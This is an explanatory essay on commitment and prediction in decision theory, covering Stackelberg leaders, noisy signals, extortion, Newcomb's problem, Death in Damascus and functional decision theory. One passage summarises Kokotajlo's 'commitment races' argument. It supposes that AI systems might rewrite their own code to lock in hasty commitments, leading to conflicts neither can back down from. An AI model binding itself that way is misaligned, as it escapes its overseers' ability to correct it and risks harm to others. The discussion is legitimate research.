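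Some commenters on the post object that the human is a good predictor too, and they seem right. The program predicts the human's action, while the human predicts the program's policy, which is to make the best of whatever the human does. Knowing the policy is more valuable here. If the program's policy were to write 5 regardless, and the human knew it, the human would write 5 as well. The program loses $4 because it is willing to adapt to the human's choice, and its forecasting skill only tells it what to adapt to. A rock resting on a car's accelerator would win at chicken because it, by contrast, cannot adapt to the other driver.

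### When the follower cannot see clearly

The wheel thrown out in fog illustrates a serious difficulty with commitments that others can't observe clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically. The example has the same incentives as the game of Top and Bottom, so that game can illustrate Bagwell's reasoning.

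Suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees a signal of that move, which is correct 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays Bottom, it should treat a signal of "Top" as an error and go Right whatever the signal. But then the leader can switch to Top and earn 4, so the leader always playing Bottom cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is Top and Left, where the leader again earns 2.

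van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With 1% noise, the game has another equilibrium in which the leader plays Bottom 99% of the time. A "Top" signal is then equally likely to come from a real Top or a misread Bottom, so the follower is indifferent and can go Right about 49% of the time after seeing it. This is just enough of a penalty to stop the leader from preferring Top. The leader earns 2.99 on average, against 3 with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this type exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. Even at 75%, the leader earns 2.5.

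Both equilibria are mathematically sound, so the dispute is about which one players would reach. Huck and Müller tested this with economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same incentives. Forty students played under each of three conditions, in which followers saw a signal that was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. They played five rounds, each against a new opponent. At 90% accuracy, 7 of the 20 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 14 in the fifth. At 99%, the number rose from 13 to 19. In an extra ten-round session at 90%, it rose from 3 of the 11 leaders to 9.

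The leaders were learning that followers trust the signal. Across the noisy games, followers who saw the signal for the committing move gave the expected response in all but 16 of 212 cases. However, the sample was small, and inexperienced players at the higher noise level behaved somewhat as Bagwell's result suggests. Many theoretical models of learning also converge on the equilibrium in which leaders have no advantage. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that a little noise destroys the advantage of commitment among people.

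Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with any number of players, and leaving aside games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the perfect-observation outcomes approximately survives a small amount of noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* replaces noise with a small loss to the follower for observing the leader, like the compute used to simulate a program. In many standard games, this loss reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe the leader, because a follower who is sure what the leader has done will not check, and without checks the leader has no reason to keep its word. The advantage of commitment returns if the players are imperfectly rational and sometimes make mistakes.

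### Predictable payers

An agent may also be predictable in a way that invites exploitation. If demanding $100 from a shopkeeper costs an extortionist $20 in effort and risk, the demand is worth making when the chance of payment is above one in five. A shopkeeper who always pays can therefore expect repeated demands.

This shopkeeper is vulnerable because others can predict that the shopkeeper will pay. An equally predictable shopkeeper who always refused would be a poor target, and Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a program that faces blackmail by computer virus. Becoming unpredictable would be a weaker defence, since a shopkeeper who tossed a coin over each demand would still yield an average of $50 a visit.

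A reputation for refusing deters only extortionists who know about it and take it into account, and some will not have heard of it. Suppose each demand is for $100 and refusing it leads to $300 of damage. Someone who pays ten demands a year loses $1,000, while a known refuser who still faces one demand loses $300. But if four of the ten extortionists ignored reputations, the refuser would lose $1,200, which is more than paying all ten would cost.

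### Races to commit

If committing first is valuable, both sides may try to do it. In the game of chicken, two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash. Von Stengel notes that letting players choose when to move is awkward in a basic economic model, because either both want to move first or both want to move second.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that races to make commitments could be a serious danger with advanced AI systems. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before learning about the other's. When an agent commits matters less than whether it has already learned of the other's commitment. An agent that stops to think may work out what its rival has committed to and then find that its best option is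 to yield. This rewards hasty commitments, which are more likely to be bad ones.

The number game illustrates the possible cost. Suppose each player can either commit to 9 or wait. If only one commits, the other writes 1. If both wait, each gets $5. Committing is the better choice unless the other player is more than 80% likely to commit. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits 80% of the time, so both commit and get nothing in 64% of games. Each earns $1.80 on average, compared with the $5 each would get if both waited.

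People rarely get into such fights, partly because they have reputations to protect and find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo expects both restraints to be weaker for AI systems, which might commit by altering their own code. He imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down. He presents the argument tentatively and says he is not certain the problem is big.

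An agent can discourage others from racing to commit first by giving in to their demands only some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets $6. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is no better than an even split. The agent would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. This is called a mixed commitment, in which the odds are public but the result of the random draw is secret. It limits the damage from an honest disagreement about what is fair, because the agents can still reach a deal. An agent that refused every demand above $5 would also deter bullies, but it would never reach a deal with a rival who sincerely believed that $6 was fair.

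Another idea is to commit before simulating the rival. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally relied on this. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now defends the scheme only as a way to stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

Revisable commitments let an agent change course when it discovers a type of opponent it had never considered. Suppose a driver in a game of chicken commits to going straight, expecting any rival who can predict this to swerve. It then meets a rival heading straight for it and realises for the first time that some drivers never swerve. A revisable commitment lets the driver ask what it would have chosen if it had known about such rivals from the start.

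Whether the driver should give way to rivals who drive straight depends on how many rivals are reckless, because an ordinary rival who can predict that the driver will give way will drive straight too. With the payoffs above, a driver who always gives way to such rivals gets −1 every time. One who never gives way gets 1 against ordinary rivals and −10 against reckless ones, which averages 1 − 11c if a fraction c of rivals are reckless. Holding firm is therefore better if fewer than 2 in 11 rivals (about 18%) are reckless, because giving way would then lose more to ordinary rivals imitating reckless ones than it would save by avoiding crashes.

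## The causal view, on which a past prediction is a fixed fact

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gains because the other driver sees this and then swerves. The right choice is less clear when the other side has already acted on a forecast and will do nothing more. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause and holds fixed whatever they cannot affect, including a forecast made yesterday. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well the agent would expect things to go on learning that it had chosen them, so it can favor an action because that action is strong evidence that the forecast was favorable.

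### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after its inventor, William Newcomb. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the conditions in detail. A predictor examines a participant and then fills two boxes. It always puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the participant to take both. The participant has plenty of time to think before choosing and knows that the predictor is usually right.

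| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the two theories' formulas side by side:

Evidential: V(A) = sum over S of P(S | A) × D(S, A)

Causal: U(A) = sum over S of P(S) × D(S, A)

Here A is an action, S is a state of the world, such as the opaque box being full, and D is how desirable the result is. The evidential formula uses the probability of each state given the action, while the causal formula uses the probability of the state alone, which makes sense if the action cannot affect the state. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* explains a more general causal formula by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which weights each outcome by the probability that it would come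 about if the agent performed the action.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential values in dollars are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

To calculate the causal values, let p be the participant's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. The predictor's accuracy affects these values only through p. Participants who think they are equally likely to choose either way have p = 0.5, so the values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Those who are sure they will take both have p = 0.01, so the values are $10,000 and $11,000. On both theories, then, someone who takes both boxes should expect about $11,000, but the theories differ on whether that is a reason to take only one.

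The evidential formula favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, while the causal formula favours both boxes at any accuracy, so the two can conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect.

### The argument for taking both boxes

The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the participant's choice cannot change them. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever is inside, so it seems unnecessary for the participant to hear the advice before following it.

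The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential view, replies that someone who learns what is in the box faces a different problem from someone who does not. The participant's choice is evidence about the contents only until the participant learns them, so different choices may be rational before and after. This reply is consistent, but it gives weight to evidence about something the participant cannot change, which causal theorists reject.

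Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* illustrates the disagreement with a simpler case. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, each hold $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 if it expected the agent to take Righty. An evidential reasoner would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. An onlooker who can see into both boxes knows that the payment gains the agent nothing, because both hold the same amount. Gallow calls the attraction of Lefty an illusion of control, in which the agent confuses control over what to believe with control over the world.

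People who take one box often ask those who take both, "Why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is 99% accurate, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Most of those who took both boxes had no million available to them when they chose. Lewis quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Comparing the two groups' incomes is therefore unfair, because the predictor offered them different sums.

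Neal supports this reply with an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor surveys a city and fills everyone's opaque box if most residents would take one box, or leaves them all empty if most would take both. Residents know that 80% of them choose the same way, but not which way. A typical resident who takes one box has evidence that most others would too, so the evidential formula values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet in any such city, residents who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than neighbours who take one. In the standard problem, the predictor treats neighbours differently, and those who take one box do go home richer.

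### Committing before the prediction

Causal decision theory allows an agent to become someone who takes one box, as long as this happens before the prediction. Suppose a participant can sign a binding pledge to take one box before the 99% predictor examines anyone. The pledge causes the predictor to expect one box, so a participant who signs should expect $990,000. A causal reasoner who doesn't sign will take both boxes and should expect $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the pledge, for the same reason that the driver throws out the steering wheel.

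The pledge has to be binding, because once the boxes are full the participant would gain $1,000 by breaking it, and a good predictor would foresee this. It also has to be made before the prediction. A causal reasoner who could change its way of deciding at noon would have reason to take one box whenever the prediction came after noon and was influenced by the change. If the predictor had filled the boxes that morning, the reasoner would still have reason to take both. Neal therefore treats time to deliberate after the prediction as essential to the problem, since earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

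### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the causal recommendation is the same whatever the participant expects to do. *Death in Damascus* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes a case in which the recommendation keeps changing as the agent's expectation changes. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned all along to meet him, and Death finds him there. Suppose the man knows that he will die only if he is in the city named in Death's appointment book, which Death wrote weeks ago using highly reliable predictions.

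Khan adds a small cost of fleeing. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the journey costs 1:

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 10 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. Once the man has decided to stay, Death is almost certainly in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 8.9. Once he has decided to flee, Death is almost certainly in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying is worth 9.9. Each choice looks like a mistake as soon as he makes it. An evidential reasoner compares 0.1 with −0.9 and stays, since he will probably die either way and may as well avoid the journey.

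A causal reasoner could avoid the loop by ignoring what its own plans reveal, but Arbital's *Death in Damascus* shows that this can fail badly. Suppose the man almost never travels, so he starts out 99.99% sure that Death is in Damascus. He flees to Aleppo, confident that he will live, because he ignores the fact that his decision to flee is strong evidence that Death is there.

### Choices that survive being made

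The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to bring evidential decision theory closer to the causal verdicts. He proposed that agents should make only ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best to an agent who knows it is going to make them. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box should be 99% sure that it is full, and would then expect $990,000 from taking it alone and $991,000 from taking both. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take both expects $11,000 from both and $10,000 from one, so taking both is ratifiable.

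In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper accept this result as correct. Gallow considers it a flaw, because permission to do something should not disappear when one acts on it. But Gallow also sees something right in the result, since whichever city the man enters, the other one would have saved him.

In other cases, more than one option passes the test. In Gallow's Cake in Damascus, a fairy godmother leaves a cake in whichever city she expects the agent to visit. Someone who has decided on either city should expect to find the cake there, so both choices are ratifiable and the test does not determine which to make.

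### Deliberating until beliefs settle

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a gradual process. An agent starts with some probability of choosing each action, works out what this implies about the prediction, and then shifts towards whichever action looks better. It shifts faster when the difference in expected value is larger. Deliberation ends when the agent becomes certain of one action or no longer has a reason to shift.

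In Death in Damascus, let f be the man's probability of fleeing. His probability that Death is in Damascus is then d = 0.99(1 − f) + 0.01f = 0.99 − 0.98f. Staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d − 1. If he starts at f = 0.1, staying is worth about 1.1 and fleeing about 7.9, so he leans further towards fleeing. If he starts at f = 0.8, the values are about 7.9 and 1.1, so he leans back towards staying. The two are equal when d = 0.55, which makes f about 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, but these payoffs and a 99% predictor give 0.449.)

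Theorists differ on what the man should do at that point. In Skyrms's model he can choose only definite actions, so he remains undecided. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce recommend the mixed act of fleeing with that probability. Joyce says that an agent with a random device can use it to carry out the mix, and that every option is permissible at that point because all have the same expected value. In Newcomb's problem, the same causal deliberation always ends with taking both boxes.

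Arbital raises two difficulties for the mixed act. If all options look equally good, the theory needs an extra rule to explain why the agent should choose this particular mix. Also, a man who notices he is on the road to Aleppo will want to turn back.

If the man has private randomness, such as a coin toss that Death cannot foresee, he has an even chance of surviving wherever Death is waiting, just as a fair coin protects the Mismatcher. Death is then no longer 99% accurate about him. If Death can foresee how his wavering will end, his deliberation will still settle on the belief that he has a roughly even chance of surviving, although on Death's record 99 in 100 people in his position die.

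Simon Huttegger used a similar process to try to reconcile the two theories. As evidential reasoners learn about their own beliefs and desires, their final choice should give them less and less evidence about the prediction. In Huttegger's model, the probability of each state given one action therefore moves towards its probability given the other. Once the two are equal, the evidential and causal formulas give the same answer, which in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. Huttegger acknowledges that the process can fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover by thinking.

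Khan finds that the reconciliation breaks down in Death in Damascus. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays, and t the probability that Death is there if he flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10t, so they are equal when s + t = 0.9. The points that satisfy this equation form what Khan calls the plane of indifference. Khan assumes that s and t move towards each other at the same speed, which keeps their sum constant. With a 99% predictor, s + t = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which is above 0.9, so the evidential reasoner becomes certain to stay. If Death were right only 80% of the time about people who flee, the sum would be 0.81 and the reasoner would become certain to flee. The reasoner would reach the causal mix only if s and t followed a very particular route.

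### A bet on the predictor

Ahmed uses a two-stage problem, Newcomb insurance, to argue that causal reasoners can also make choices that they could have improved on whatever the predictor did. The opaque box now holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the participant has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals in dollars are:

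| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet "right"** | 125 | −75 |
| **Take one, bet "wrong"** | 75 | 75 |
| **Take both, bet "right"** | 25 | 25 |
| **Take both, bet "wrong"** | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is 80% accurate, a participant who has already chosen expects to gain $5 by betting "right" and lose $5 by betting "wrong". Causal and evidential reasoners therefore both bet "right". But for each plan that ends in betting "right", another plan pays $50 more in both columns. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" is no special objection to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

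Neal replies that an ordinary predictor could not be this accurate. Someone using causal decision theory to choose a whole plan would waver between the two plans that end in betting "wrong", because leaning towards either makes the other look better. When time ran out, the choice would depend on stray thoughts and exact timing, which are effectively random. This argument is plausible for people, but less so for a program without private randomness. Neal notes that a predictor could perfectly predict an artificial participant by copying it together with its artificial surroundings.

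### News from the future

An agent might get information from the future itself, perhaps from a time traveller. Lewis thought such cases were much more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues that foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future events it is about, raises no new problem for causal decision theory.

Some apparent problems come from a poor account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose an agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle reveals that it will land tails. Under a theory that still uses the 50% chance, the bet is worth $25 and the agent should take it. Gallow instead holds fixed everything that does not causally depend on the choice, including how the coin lands. The bet is then certain to lose $50, so the agent should refuse it.

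Other cases are old problems in a new form. Suppose an agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin usually lands tails, and no money depends on it. An oracle says that whichever coin the agent flips will land tails. As in Death in Damascus, each choice makes the other look better. If the agent flips black, it loses $90 and would have done better to flip white. If it flips white, the oracle's prediction is only about the white coin, so flipping black would have been worth $30 on average.

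Gallow also warns against treating a prophecy as an excuse. If an oracle says that an agent will take $1 when it could have $100, the agent should still take the $100, because the agent knows that the prophecy will come true only if it chooses the $1.

This defence works only if causal theorists can say what stays fixed, which is difficult. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together settle what an agent will do, so one can't hold both fixed while imagining a different choice. Suppose a scientist can endorse a deterministic theory by lowering an arm or reject it by raising the arm. If only the past stays fixed, then if the scientist raised the arm, the theory would be false and rejecting it would be correct. This reasoning favours rejecting the theory even when the scientist has strong evidence for it.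 Holding only the laws fixed causes a similar problem with beliefs about the past.

### How the predictor does it

Neal argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. One realistic method is to sort people into categories, such as education or family background, and look up what others in each category did. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers, where a predictor with access to library records, church lists or bowling scores is right 80% of the time. Participants have only a vague idea why the predictions are accurate. Whatever the explanation, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so Neal recommends it.

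Neal compares this to a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. The comparison works best if participants know little about their category. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor relies on this category, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Even an evidential reasoner would then take both.

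For an accuracy of around 99.99%, Neal thinks a predictor would need to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. If a good enough simulation is conscious, a participant who is deliberating cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy. The original gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The copy's choice determines what goes into the opaque box, so by taking one box it causes the original to receive $1 million. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the causal advantage of taking one box is:

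½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theory now recommends taking one box, while still holding that choices cannot change the past. The two choices are equally good when the probability of being the copy is 1 in 1,001, and one box is better at any higher probability. This requires the copy to care what happens to the original. If it does not, only the case in which the participant is the original matters, and the usual argument for taking both boxes applies again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that thinks almost exactly as the original does.

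Randomising can also help if the predictor runs several simulations. Nozick had ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, but Neal sees no good reason for the rule. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and that the original and all three copies take one box with probability p, each drawing independently. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A participant has a 3/4 chance of being a copy and a 1/4 chance of being the original, so the two choices are equally good when:

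¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = ¼ × $1,000

The relevant solution is p ≈ 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single copy taking both boxes does not change the majority, so the original can occasionally collect the extra $1,000 at little risk. This strategy earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. It is also stable, because a participant who moved away from this probability in either direction would have a reason to return to it.

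Neal leaves open whether a predictor could fall between these two kinds. Such a predictor would model someone's reasoning far more closely than any set of categories could, without creating a conscious copy that the person might turn out to be. The causal argument for taking both boxes would still apply. Functional decision theory, a rival that treats a choice as settling the output of every copy of the agent's decision procedure, would recommend taking one box if the predictor's model contained a copy of that procedure.

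## The policy view, on which one chooses what others will predict

A causal reasoner facing Newcomb's problem would pay up to $979,000 for a binding pledge to take one box, as long as the pledge came before the prediction. On the policy view, an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, and it needs no pledge to do so, because a good predictor will foresee that the agent decides this way and treat it accordingly.

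### Choosing the output of a procedure

The best-known version of this view is functional decision theory (FDT). In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) ask each agent to think of itself as carrying out a decision procedure that may also be running elsewhere. A predictor that works through the agent's reasoning runs the same procedure, or something close to it. The agent should therefore ask which output would have the best results if the procedure gave that output everywhere it runs.

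Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. It is more than a correlation. Two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

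The causal and functional formulas differ in one place:

Causal: U(a) = sum over s of P(s | do(action = a)) × u(a, s)

Functional: U(a) = sum over s of P(s | do(output of procedure = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a state of the world, u is the value of the result, and "do" means setting something by hand and changing only what depends on it. Soares and Levinstein's slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Yesterday's prediction stays the same if the agent imagines changing its physical action, but it changes if the agent imagines changing the output of its procedure.

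In Death in Damascus, an FDT agent expects to meet Death in either city, so it stays and saves the cost of the journey. In a variant, survival is worth $1,000, travel is free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a coin for $1. Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. An FDT agent expects certain death without the coin and an even chance of survival with it, so it buys the coin. A causal reasoner treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever probabilities it gives the two cities, one of them offers at least an even chance of survival for free, so buying the coin seems to waste a dollar. Soares and Levinstein allow that some version of causal theory might avoid this result. The case shows that the policy view can favour being unpredictable when the agent would want a predictor to find it unpredictable.

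### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. It differs from FDT in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, which the agent would withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect a false promise with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1 million.

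Once in the city, a causal reasoner has nothing to gain by paying. An evidential reasoner already knows that it has survived, so paying would only be news that it is $1,000 poorer. Both can work this out in the desert, which means that neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays. The average losses are:

Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

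Would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Being someone who pays is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential reasoner who can see the money takes both, because its choice is no longer evidence of what the box holds. FDT still recommends one box. With a 99% predictor, and assuming that any agent who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000, the averages are:

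Would take one: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Would take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The gap of $979,010 is the same as the hitchhiker's. Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer explain the difference, and they distrust intuitions that depend so much on the story.

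They also point out that an evidential reasoner would pay to be blindfolded before seeing the transparent boxes. They count this against the theory because a rational agent should never expect information to make it worse off. That principle is sound when no other agents are involved, but it is doubtful in games. In chicken, a driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window would have been better off if the other had known that the driver wasn't looking.

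FDT tells agents to choose a policy for its effects, not for the good news it would bring. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. An honest, perfect predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 in exactly two situations: the house is clean and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying means that the house is clean. But owners who pay have termites just as often as owners who refuse. They also get the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is clean, and paying it costs them $990 on average. An FDT agent refuses, because its decision procedure affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

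### Where the theories part

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce these disagreements to two questions. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the decision, a node for the prediction and a node for the payoff, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever governs each of these, including the agent's decision rule, which says what it would do on each observation. An arrow runs from that rule to the predictor's way of predicting. Each theory then calculates an average payoff differently:

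Evidential: E[U | D = d, observations]

Causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations]

Functional: E[U | do(R = r)]

D is the decision, R is the decision rule and U is the payoff. The functional formula changes the rule instead of the decision. It also omits the agent's observations, a feature MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. In FDT, a change in the rule also changes every other instance of it, which ordinary causation does not allow.

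The last point matters in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Each twin gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Combining the options gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| **Causal** | Both | Both | Defect |
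| **Functional, with updating** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| **Evidential, updateless** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Causal, updateless** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Functional (FDT)** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the choice depends on whether the agent updates on what it sees. Even a causal theory takes one box if it evaluates rules without updating. Only the twin prisoner's dilemma requires FDT's wider idea of dependence, though evidential theories cooperate there without it.

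One can hold the policy view without accepting all of FDT. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* develops a policy-based theory that keeps ordinary causal dependence. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only statistics about how rules and payoffs are correlated. An FDT agent, by contrast, has to know what would change if every instance of its rule changed, and nobody can yet say how it could learn this from observation.

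### Predictions about what never happens

When the boxes are transparent, a predictor that simply forecasts what the agent will do can be wrong whatever it forecasts. Suppose an agent takes one box only when the million is missing. If the predictor predicts one box and puts the million in, the agent takes both. If it predicts both and leaves the million out, the agent takes one. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the boxes full, whether or not the agent ever sees them full.

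Predictors can therefore be straight or counterfactual. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast out of the agent's sight, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The driver in the desert has to judge what the hitchhiker would do in the city, which the hitchhiker may never reach. The newcomer that stays out of a market for fear of a price war makes the same kind of forecast.

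A counterfactual predictor is in effect another player who best-responds to the agent's policy, so the agent is like a Stackelberg leader. Leaders often have to follow through on an action that is no longer their best option, like the leader who committed to Bottom when Top had a higher payoff. Game theorists accept that a leader will follow through if something binds it to its commitment. Defenders of the policy view add that following through is rational even without anything binding the leader.

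### A bomb and a ransom

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the policy view can give absurd advice. In a case called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, and her note explains that she put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have omitted the bomb. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent will never meet another predictor, or anyone else, yet functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box.

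Going left looks excellent as a policy. An agent who would go left even after reading the note saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb. The policy's average cost is the error rate times the value of the agent's life, and this exceeds $100 only if that life is worth more than $10²⁶.

MacAskill replies that average results are irrelevant to an agent who can see the bomb. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of every option's result should choose the option with the best result. Causal and evidential reasoners both follow it here and pay the $100.

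Bomb is strange partly because the predictor has no reason to care what the agent does. Ransomware has the same structure, but its predictor has a motive. An extortionist can lock a company's data and demand payment. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted effort and attracted police attention, so it first predicts whether a company would pay and attacks only those it expects to pay. A company that would refuse is rarely attacked, but if the extortionist wrongly expects it to pay, the company loses data that a payment would have saved.

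Suppose the ransom is $100,000, losing the data would cost $2 million, and the extortionist is equally likely to misjudge a payer and a refuser:

| Extortionist's error rate | Average loss if the company would pay | Average loss if it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) | $95,238 | $95,238 |
| 10% | $90,000 | $200,000 |

In general, if the error rate is e, the ransom is d and the loss is L, refusing is the better policy when eL < (1 − e)d, or equivalently when e < d/(L + d). The threshold in Bomb is $100/L instead, because the right-hand box costs $100 whatever the predictor expected.

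Refusing to pay fails when the extortionist is too likely to mistake a refuser for a payer. As with the shopkeeper, refusing works only against extortionists who take it into account. A company may find it hard to learn whether they do, and with a threshold of 4.8%, even a small chance of a mistake can make refusing the worse policy.

### Following through when it hurts

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict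 from neutral premises.

Defenders of FDT can reply with the hitchhiker case. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is certain of the result of either choice and does better by keeping the money, so paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay has already made an exception to the principle. This reply is good against people who would pay for strategic reasons, but less convincing against those who would pay out of gratitude or honesty, because they see a value in paying that isn't counted in the $1,000.

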